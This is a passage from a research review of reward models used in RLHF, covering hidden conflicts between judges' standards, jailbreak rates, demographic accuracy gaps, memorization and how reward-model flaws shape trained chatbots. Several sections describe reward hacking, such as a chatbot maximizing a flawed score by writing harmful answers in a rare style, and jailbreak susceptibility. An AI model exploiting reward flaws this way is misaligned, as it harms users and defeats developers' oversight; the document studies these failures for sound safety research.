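where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Another version learns the probabilities of ten possible scores. A response that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other should get a wide range. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a score near the bottom of the range, such as the 1% quantile, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ in the first version. If a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its 1% quantile is about −1.3. A refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of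 0.5 has a quantile of about −0.7, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

| Reward model | Judgments used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
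| DPL with ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of judgment has a jailbreak rate close to the midpoint of the two specialized models, as one would expect if it averages the two standards. DPL slightly raised the jailbreak rate until the researchers ranked responses by the low quantile. With that ranking, the better DPL version preferred the harmful response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The other version preferred it in 38, an improvement small enough to be chance.

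DPL also detected the conflict without information about which standard the judges had used. The researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version of DPL, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

The experiment is good evidence that hidden conflict can make a reward model prefer harmful responses, but not that it often does so in practice. The researchers had to create the hidden context by relabeling, since the original prompts revealed the standard. GPT-3.5 also agreed with human judges only 63% of the time when both applied the same standard. Finally, the researchers had the reward models rank existing responses but did not use the models to train chatbots.

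### Follow-ups and retests

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, looked for a varied set of reward models instead of one. Their algorithm shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, dropping the candidate models that rank a pair incorrectly and skipping any pair that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes to the models produces a set in which different models satisfy different internally consistent parts of the data. The jailbreak rate was 17.6% when the researchers averaged the models' scores and 15.0% when they used the 10th percentile, with about 66% accuracy on helpfulness. The lower rate corresponds to 28 of 187 pairs, against 25 for the best version of DPL, so the methods are about equally good on this test. This test was not an independent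 replication, because the researchers built on the original preference model, and their figures for the earlier methods are identical to the original ones.

They also point out that DPL can't show whether the people who dislike one response are the same people who dislike the next, because it gives each response a separate range. This makes no difference to a single answer, but over a series of decisions it could hide a minority that loses every time.

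Zhang and colleagues tested DPL more independently, on real disagreements between people. The original version with mean and variance predicted 53% of individual choices in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for a standard reward model. The researchers also measured how often a model rated a divisive pair as more contested than a pair on which people agreed, where guessing would give 50%. The original version did so 55% and 57% of the time. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, did so 62% and 58% of the time with no loss of accuracy. For standard reward models, they treated a small lead in score as a sign of disagreement and got between 40% and 49%. Disagreement should in theory shrink the lead, but it did not in these data, so a developer can't find contested comparisons by looking for close scores.

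*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons alone can't determine DPL's variances, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices the same. A developer therefore can't treat a variance as an absolute amount of disagreement. This doesn't overturn the jailbreak results, since doubling everything changes neither $r^2$ nor the order of the low quantiles. The paper solves the problem by adding two rough labels to each response, for instance whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. If 84% of judges call a response acceptable, 50% call it good, and the two thresholds are one point apart, its standard deviation must be about one point. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they could pass on those models' errors.

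When developers know which standard each judge applied, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harm, as a method called Safe-RLHF does. This does not prevent all jailbreaks. In a test in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a chatbot trained with Safe-RLHF gave unsafe responses to 86 of 200 jailbreak prompts, compared with 17 for a revised method. Hidden conflict between the judges' standards is therefore at most one cause of jailbreaks.

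### When disagreement marks a weak point

A stable difference in taste gives little reason to expect failures elsewhere, but disagreement makes a model fragile when strong opposing preferences nearly cancel out. In the worked example, A leads by only 0.12, and B would lead by the same amount if the minority's share of judges grew from 20% to 30%. Optimization with a penalty $\beta$ of 0.02 for moving away from the original language model turns a lead of 0.12 into odds of producing A that are about 400 times higher. A modest change in who judges could therefore switch the trained model from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other.

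The jailbreak experiment involves a more serious kind of fragility. Helpfulness and harmlessness agree on most ordinary requests, so a reward model that blends them can look fine on average. The requests on which they conflict are distinguishing cases, and attackers look for them. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign of danger because it is most common on the requests where the blended score is least reliable.

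Contested refusals seem to be a weak area for this reason. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that reward models contradicted one another about how to handle harmful requests and often ranked partial compliance lowest, though users liked it best. Zhang and colleagues found that, on pairs where people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, a language model acting as judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also used a version of DPL to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's automatic judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer who chose models by their WildBench scores would therefore favor compliance on prompts where people disagree about whether it is safe.

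## How large are the gaps in reward models?

Audits of reward models report gaps from 0.8 percentage points to 263%. The range is wide mainly because researchers compared different things. Some compared how well a reward model predicts different people's choices, and others compared how it scores different subjects or styles of answer. The results also depend on the size of each group, and some of the largest gaps may come from only a handful of participants.

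### Gaps between people

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from dozens of countries talked to 21 language models, rated the responses from 1 to 100 and answered a survey about themselves. The study turned the ratings into pairs and calculated how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the person had rated higher. For each of nine personal attributes, it reports the difference in agreement between the highest and lowest groups. This difference is usually larger than the subgroup gap, which compares a group with the average.

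| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Median gap over nine models (points) | Range of gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 2.3 | 0.8–5.6 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 3.1 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 3.6 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 4.4 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 5.8 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 6.0 | 3.5–8.4 |
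| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 10.1 | 7.8–16.1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion arise because the people who label preference data are unevenly spread around the world. Training data do seem to matter, since two of the reward models were built from the same 7-billion-parameter language model but trained on different comparisons, and their gaps by religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues also tentatively suggest that larger models are fairer, but the evidence is thin because the largest model had the smallest gap by age and the largest gap by religion.

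A reward model can have a small gap and still be poor, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time for every group. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to score different groups' viewpoints equally. The average gap fell from nearly 6 points to just over 3, but the models' scores on a standard benchmark also fell, by 3 to 11 points.

In another experiment, the researchers had language models answer controversial questions as members of a particular group. Reward models gave an average score of −6.33 to answers written as a non-religious person and −7.23 to those written as a Buddhist. If the scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.9 means that the non-religious answer would win about 71% of the time. But no Buddhist wrote or judged any of these answers, so the result shows how reward models score a language model's imitation of Buddhists.

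Elle also measured people, but by their opinions instead of their choices between responses. Seven reward models scored each possible answer to multiple-choice questions, many of them from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores to percentages and compared these with the share of each group that gave each answer. Alignment ranges from 0, when the percentages are as different as possible, to 1, when they are identical. For example, if a group splits 60/40 on a two-answer question and the converted scores split 80/20, the alignment is 0.8 under a distance measure that Elle used for the surveys.

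Overall alignment with the people in PRISM ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 and depended more on the reward model than on the group. Part of that variation may come from the scale of the scores rather than from opinions. If a reward model scores one answer 1 point above the other, converting the scores to percentages gives 73% and 27%. Doubling all the scores would leave every ranking the same but change the percentages to 88% and 12%.

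The order of the groups is more informative. On the opinion surveys, the rank correlation between reward models averaged 0.67, where 1 means that all of them put the groups in the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. This pattern may not reflect bias, because a reward model whose scores barely differ will look closer to groups whose members are evenly split than to groups whose members mostly agree.

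Telling the reward models which group to represent had very little effect, and most did better without the instruction. The instruction should help if the groups want different things, but these models may never have learned to use it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree. Most of the data are also from 2024.

### Gaps between requests and between styles

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reward models on 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight fields. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. The study describes its groups as occupations, such as physicists and economists, but it varied the subject of the request. It assumed that the abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model would give each field the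 same average score.

The unfairness measure is the difference between the highest and lowest field averages, divided by the overall average. The results ranged from 9.78% to 262.89%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For example, if the field averages run from 1 to 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the measure is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9% without changing any ranking.

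Song and colleagues also report a test statistic that is sounder because it doesn't depend on the zero point. It implies that the field accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model. The figure is 16% for the model that ranked highest on a standard benchmark, which makes it one of the worst on this measure. The researchers concluded that the best reward models are also the fairest because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest percentages on the measure that does depend on the zero point.

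Even a large difference of this kind might do no harm, because RLHF depends only on how rewards differ between responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add three points to every answer about physics without changing which answer to a given question scores highest or what the language model would ideally learn to write.

*RMGAP* tests reward models on response styles. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. The language models then wrote four requests, each calling for one of the responses. In one task, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop called for a long, casual one.

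The best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of four only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. If that model's errors on different pairs were independent, it would rank the right response above all three alternatives only 34% of the time (0.7³). It actually did so 49.16% of the time, so its errors were concentrated on certain requests.

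Each request makes clear what the user wants, so hidden disagreement between users is less likely to explain these errors than it is in PRISM. However, language models decided which response was right, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand. A fixed preference for one style would not explain all the errors. When the researchers reworded a request twice without changing its meaning, the model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in only 58% of cases, and the model that scored 49.27% did so in 16%.

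These headline scores are averages over all styles, so they do not show which users would get poor answers. Scores also varied by type of request. The model with the best pairwise accuracy picked the right response 56% of the time in ordinary chat and 42% in mathematics and coding.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

A reward model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is

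$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ the number of comparisons. With a true accuracy of 65% and 100 comparisons, the standard error is 4.8 points, so any result between about 56% and 74% is unremarkable.

Picking the worst of many groups makes the problem larger. Suppose an audit covers 20 groups with 100 comparisons each, and the reward model's true accuracy is 65% for every group. The lowest of 20 independent results falls on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, at about 56%, and the highest is about 74%. The audit would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst groups, larger than any gap in the PRISM audit, even though no real gap exists.

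Most groups in PRISM supplied far more than 100 comparisons, but some religious groups did not. Only three participants were Sikh, five were Hindu and six followed a folk religion. The three Sikh participants rated responses in 52 conversation turns, or roughly 130 pairs. If the true accuracy were 65% for all ten religious groups, and each group's number of pairs were proportional to how often its members rated responses, the measured gap between the best and worst groups would still average about 7 percentage points.

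That calculation treats every comparison as independent, but one person's choices may be consistently easier to predict than another's. With $m$ comparisons per person, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a reward model's results on two comparisons by the same person. PRISM has about 41 comparisons per person. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.05, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large, and chance would produce an average gap of about 13 points between religions. The gaps that Li and colleagues found ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 points, so they could be mostly noise.

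The gaps by location are harder to explain by chance. The smallest location group has 43 people, and by the same calculations, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 2 to 4 points. The median gap was 5.8 points.

The researchers' test found a significant difference between religions for eight of the nine reward models, but this doesn't settle which gaps are real. The result could reflect a small difference between the 458 Christians and the 711 non-religious participants, while the largest gap comes from only three Sikhs. The test also treats each person's comparisons as independent. All nine reward models were compared against the same participants, so if those three Sikhs were unusual, they would affect all nine results. Similar gaps in several models are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem.

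It is better to identify the worst group with one set of data and measure its accuracy with another. An auditor splits the people in every group into two halves, identifies the lowest-scoring group in the first half, and reports that group's accuracy in the second. If all 20 groups have a true accuracy of 65%, the worst group might score 56% in the first half, but its expected score in the second is 65%. If one group's true accuracy is 50%, it will usually come last in the first half and score around 50% in the second. The split should be by person, because otherwise the same people's habits would affect both halves. This method leaves only half the data for measuring accuracy, and it is not much use for a group of three people.

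### The agreement ceiling

Some groups are harder to predict than others because their members disagree among themselves. If 70% of a group prefers one response and 30% the other, a reward model that can't tell the members apart will match at most 70% of their choices on that pair. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy such a model could reach for a group across all pairs.

An auditor can estimate the ceiling from how often two randomly chosen members make the same choice. If a share $s$ of the group prefers the more popular response in every pair, two members agree with probability $A = s^2 + (1-s)^2$, and the ceiling is

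$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate for one group and 60% for another. Members of the first group agree with each other 82% of the time, which limits the model's accuracy to 90%, while members of the second agree 58% of the time, which limits it to 70%. The model picks the more popular response in three quarters of the pairs for both groups, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60. The ten-point gap comes entirely from greater disagreement within the second group.

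In practice, some pairs divide a group more than others, so the ceiling lies between $A$ and the value from the formula. For the second group, that range is 58% to 70%.

Estimating the ceiling requires several members of a group to judge the same pair. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so there is no direct way to measure how much of the gap by location comes from disagreement within each region. A low ceiling can also have different causes. The group may contain two camps that each agree internally, in which case splitting it would raise the ceiling, or its members may have judged carelessly.

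### What reward models memorize

A low score on new comparisons doesn't show whether the reward model also failed to fit a group's comparisons in training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the two separately. They define the counterfactual memorization of a comparison as

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{seen in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{not seen}\big]$$

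where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. If reward models that trained on a comparison give the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and otherwise identical models that did not train on it give 0.6, its counterfactual memorization is 0.3. A value near zero can mean that the models do well in both cases or badly in both, so the researchers also analyzed the two terms separately.

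They used about 58,000 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, a dataset whose English part covers about 770 people in India and the United States. They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset. All of a person's comparisons went into the same 20 subsets, so the other five models could be tested on that person's comparisons without having trained on any of them.

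The reward models were small, with one billion parameters. To bring out memorization, the researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen comparisons peaked after one. Final accuracy on unseen comparisons was 63% for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment, 2 to 3 points below the peak. A shorter experiment on PRISM with models three times the size gave similar results.

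To find out what the models had memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues described each comparison by 84 features of the responses, such as length and politeness, along with information about the people and the models that wrote the responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict counterfactual memorization from this information and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. These results are associations, so they do not prove what caused the memorization.

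The more strongly people preferred one response over the other, the better the reward models did on comparisons they had seen in training, but they improved much less on unseen ones. The researchers call this a misuse of memory, since an ideal reward model would use general rules for pairs with an obvious winner and memorize only the difficult ones. In PRISM, the training method may have contributed because it used the difference between a person's ratings. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where training didn't use such information.

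The reward models also learned to favor responses from certain language models. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and people liked some of these much more than others. The reward models had no authorship labels, but they could pick up on style. On comparisons that a usually popular language model lost, the reward models did moderately worse if the comparison was in their training data and much worse if it was not. These comparisons are distinguishing cases for an authorship shortcut. A test set with responses from the same 21 language models would reward the shortcut, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on responses from language models that are not in the training data.

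Length had a similar effect in PRISM. The reward models predicted unseen choices well when the person had chosen the longer response, but had to memorize many of the cases where the person had chosen the shorter one. In some of the most heavily memorized comparisons, the chosen response was a single word. In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote all the responses, different measures of length and complexity gave conflicting results, so the finding may not hold for every dataset.

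The reward models also did much worse when a person preferred a response in a language other than English, but only on comparisons they had not seen. Only about 1% of PRISM's comparisons had one response in English and one in another language. The gap seems to come from having too few examples, since the models could learn the individual cases but not a rule that covered new ones.

### Less educated users in Community Alignment

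In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found an especially large drop in performance on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. These people made up about 14% of users and supplied 22% of the comparisons. In the analysis of the small network, the slope for membership in this group was −0.82 for performance on unseen comparisons and −0.59 for seen ones. These slopes, which are not in percentage points, show that the reward models did worse for this group even on comparisons they had trained on, and that the disadvantage was greater on new ones.

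This is the closest published case of a minority gap and a failure to generalize appearing together. The researchers pointed to how the less educated users had joined the study, since they found no difference in the group's English proficiency or choice of topics. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of participants, which the dataset's creators had recruited specifically to include more people with less education. The researchers concluded that the reward models had memorized a trait of this group through its prompts and preferences.

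Education and recruitment wave are almost impossible to separate in these data. About 13% of all users were less educated and joined in the second wave. Only about 2%, or some 15 people, were less educated and joined in the first wave, and about 1% were more educated and joined in the second. Comparing these two small groups would produce mostly noise.

Other evidence gives some support to the recruitment explanation. If reward models generally served less educated people badly, other audits should show it too, but Li and colleagues found significant differences by education in only two of nine reward models, and Elle found that reward models' opinions were closest to those of less educated Southerners. However, Community Alignment users with some education after secondary school also had a negative slope, of −0.24 on unseen comparisons, although most of them joined in the first wave. University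 graduates had a slope of +0.07.

However, a shared trait of second-wave users doesn't easily explain the drop. When the researchers held out one of these users, most of the others stayed in the training data. If the group shared a recognizable taste, the reward model could have learned it from them and applied it to the held-out user. The poor results on unseen comparisons suggest that what the model learned from some second-wave users did not apply well to the others.

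A low agreement ceiling would produce the same pattern. The members may have wanted different things from one another or judged less consistently. If they chose at random, a reward model could memorize their old comparisons but could not be expected to get more than 50% of new ones right. Among users in this dataset who saw the same prompts and responses, the more their choices differed, the worse the reward models did on both seen and unseen comparisons. If enough second-wave users judged these shared prompts, researchers could check whether they agreed with each other less often than first-wave users did.

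The case also supports the early-warning hypothesis less than it first appears to. An ordinary subgroup score measures a group's accuracy on unseen comparisons, so the minority gap and the failure to generalize are largely the same observation. The 25 reward models also had the same design and overlapping data, so they provide little evidence about whether reward models with larger gaps fail more often elsewhere. Researchers could test this by training many different reward models on these comparisons and checking whether the gap for second-wave users predicts errors on responses from unfamiliar language models.

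## Does a reward model's weakest area predict how the trained model behaves?

An audit tests a reward model on existing responses, but in RLHF the language model writes new ones and learns to favor those that score highly. A weak area that makes up 1% of the test comparisons can therefore affect much more than 1% of what the language model writes. This depends partly on whether the reward model scores responses in that area too high or too low.

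### Overrating bad answers and underrating good ones

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a simple case where every response is either good or bad and the reward model either approves or rejects it. If a share $p$ of responses are good, and the reward model approves a share FP of the bad ones and rejects a share FN of the good ones, then

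$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{FN})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FP}}$$

With enough samples, the reward model almost always approves at least one, so this is also the share of final answers that are good.

A reward model's accuracy on a subgroup doesn't show whether it underrates good answers, which slows improvement, or overrates bad ones, which limits how much improvement is possible. Suppose a fifth of responses are good, and the developer draws several samples and picks one the reward model approves. A reward model that approves every good response and 10% of the bad ones is right 92% of the time, but only 71% of final answers are good, however many samples the developer draws. A reward model that rejects half the good responses and every bad one is right only 90% of the time, but with 50 samples, more than 99% of final answers are good.

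### Error–regret mismatch

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe the most extreme version of this problem. They call it an error–regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error but the language model that maximizes its scores behaves badly. They measure bad behavior by regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}$$

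where $J(\pi)$ is the true reward that the language model $\pi$ earns on average. Regret is 0 for the best possible behavior and 1 for the worst. A data distribution $D$ is "safe" if every reward model $\hat R$ that is close enough to the true reward $R$, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\frac{|\hat R - R|}{\mathrm{range}(R)}\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

leads to regret below a chosen limit $L$ after full optimization.

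A hypothetical chatbot receives only dangerous requests. Refusing has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer has a true reward of 0. Fluri and colleagues point out that harmful answers can come in many styles, some very rare, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space. In this example, the training data consist of 50% refusals, 49.9% ordinary harmful answers and 0.1% harmful answers with cat emojis. A reward model scores everything correctly, except that it gives the emoji answers 1.1. Its average error is 0.11% of the reward range, and it ranks a refusal above a harmful answer 99.8% of the time. But the emoji answers have the highest score, so a chatbot that maximizes the score writes nothing else, and its regret is 1.

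The reward model's accuracy on comparisons with emoji answers is 0%, which would be a clear warning to anyone who measured it. However, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer would include only about two with emojis, and few developers would think to measure accuracy on them separately.

The paper proved that this can happen whenever some badly behaved policy uses only responses that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. If every possible response appears in the data, a low enough average error rules it out, but the error has to be below roughly $0.7 \times L$ times the share of the rarest combination of prompt and response, and sometimes lower still. If that combination is one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of $L = 0.1$, the average error can be at most about 0.00000007 of the reward range. A better proof could not relax this much, because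 the bound is tight to within a factor of 1.4. In some cases no dataset is safe. For example, if 100 harmful styles have no responses in common, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of the data.

The penalty for moving away from the original language model doesn't remove the problem. If the original model gives a particular refusal half the time and a harmful answer one time in a million, but the reward model scores the harmful answer 1.8 points higher, then full optimization with $\beta$ = 0.1 makes the harmful answer over 100 times as likely as the refusal.

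These results are a good reason to look beyond average error, but they concern the worst case. A dataset counts as unsafe if one conceivable reward model has a dangerous flaw, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues do not determine how much of the misbehavior seen in practice comes from such flaws.

### Errors that do little harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the course of training rather than its end point. They analyzed policy gradient methods, which most developers use for reinforcement learning. These methods raise the probability of responses that score above the language model's current average. A response that scores below that average generally doesn't gain probability, so it rarely matters how wrong its score is.

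They also proved that mistakes about responses the language model is very unlikely to write have almost no effect. This is consistent with the emoji example because the proof covers only a limited amount of training, and the probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially as training continues. A flaw that is harmless in a short training run could therefore become important in a longer one.

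Some errors in a reward model even improve training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. A model trained on the true rewards moved toward the mediocre response, which it was initially more likely to write than the best one, and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the model learned to write the best one without stalling.

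Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. The adjusted version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some language models and measures. Like ordinary accuracy, subgroup accuracy treats harmful and harmless misrankings alike, so it could have the same weakness.

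### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The most direct evidence that a reward model's weak areas matter comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Frick, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that includes 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Arena. They measured reward models' accuracy on these comparisons, then trained a language model with each of nine reward models to see which measurements predicted the results.

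The researchers used the same language model throughout, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The researchers paired the response each reward model scored highest with another whose rank was drawn at random, then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine resulting models with each other and with three models the researchers had not trained. An Arena score summarizes how often users preferred a model's answers, and a 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of the time.

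| Reward model | Accuracy, all comparisons | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 54.0% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 45.8% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 54.7% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 1173 |
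| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 62.7% | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement.

Frick and colleagues then asked whether a reward model's weak categories predicted its Arena score better than its strong ones. The six categories were hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses. Some categories are harder for every reward model, so they rescaled the scores in each category to have the same mean and spread. For each reward model, they then took a quantile of its six scores, from 0 (its weakest category) to 1 (its strongest). For nearly every measure they tried, lower quantiles correlated better with Arena scores. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end.

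Nine models is a small sample for such a conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. The weakest category's advantage over the average is also smaller than the peak correlation suggests. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives correlations of 0.76 for the weakest category, 0.71 for the mean of all six, 0.79 for the second-weakest and 0.61 for the strongest.

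The same numbers allow a rough test of the early-warning hypothesis, which requires accuracy in the weakest category to improve predictions based on mean accuracy. With the mean held fixed, reward models with a larger gap between the mean and the weakest category tended to produce worse language models. The partial correlation is −0.51, but chance would produce one at least that strong about one time in five. For the second-weakest category it is −0.86, which on its own is unlikely to be chance, but there was no reason to choose that category in advance. The gaps are also small. Accuracy in the weakest category is only about half a point to two points below the level expected from the mean, and accuracy on the 2,564 mathematics prompts has a standard error of about one point, though some of that error cancels because all nine reward models judged the same comparisons.

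The choice of categories matters even more. The benchmark also reports accuracy on comparisons where the shorter answer won, but Frick and colleagues excluded this group from the quantile analysis. Accuracy on these comparisons has a correlation of −0.36 with Arena scores, with an interval from −0.83 to 0.40. Nemotron did best on them and produced the lowest-scoring language model, while InternLM2-7B did worst and produced the third-best. If this group counts as a seventh category, the mean predicts Arena scores better than the weakest category does. The correlation for the weakest category falls from 0.76 to 0.31, while the correlation for the mean falls only from 0.71 to 0.65.

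The group overrepresents users who like short answers, which is a good reason to leave it out, but it is also the group most likely to expose a length shortcut. A rule that always picks the longer answer gets 59.8% of all comparisons right, more than three of the nine reward models do, but only 6.1% of the comparisons in this group. Arena voters often like longer answers, so relying on length may have helped a language model win votes, and votes that favor length can't reveal the harm this reliance does.

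Frick and colleagues suggest that low quantiles predict well because "any domain weakness in a reward model can be exploited" during training. The language model had little opportunity to exploit weaknesses in their experiment, since DPO used a fixed set of 16 responses per prompt. A simpler explanation is that Arena voters asked about the same subjects that the categories cover, so a reward model that was poor at coding produced a language model that lost votes on coding, rather than one that failed in an unmeasured area.

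The categories are also mostly types of prompt, and none of them represents a group of people. The researchers measured average human preference, and they had removed unsafe prompts from the training data. The experiment therefore supports checking which subjects a reward model is weak on before using it, but it provides almost no evidence about minority groups or safety.

### Good scores and the wrong language model

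A larger study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the result depends on how developers use the reward model. It tested reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model had to pick the one correct response out of four.

Malik and colleagues found that the average scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on seven other benchmarks. With that many models, the 95% interval is only about 0.82 to 0.91, although many of them had similar training and so were not fully independent. Factuality was the most predictive area. Because the average already predicted the results well, a weak area could improve the prediction less than in Frick and colleagues' experiment, but Malik and colleagues did not report whether low quantiles predicted better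 than the average.

The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the language model they were used to train.

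How well a reward model suited the training setup mattered more than its score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the model in training were built on different starting models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then brought little or no improvement. Changing the strength of the penalty did not remove this drop, and other benchmarks did not detect it either. A smaller drop occurred when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

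A plausible reason is that a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of responses it learned from, and a language model from another lineage writes different ones. If so, a reward model that is safe to use with one language model could be misleading with another. The weak area that matters most would then depend on which language model the developer trains, and it may not be a category in any benchmark.

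Reward models can also share the same weakest area on a benchmark. All of the leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on following precise instructions, such as writing without the letter "u". To find out where a reward model is unusually weak, a developer has to compare it with other reward models in each area, as Frick and colleagues did.

### Does accuracy on personal preferences predict better?

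*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of minority preferences. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met these wishes and another that ignored them. Human raters gave both responses high marks for general quality but very different marks for meeting the user's wishes. The best reward model picked the response that met the user's wishes about three quarters of the time.

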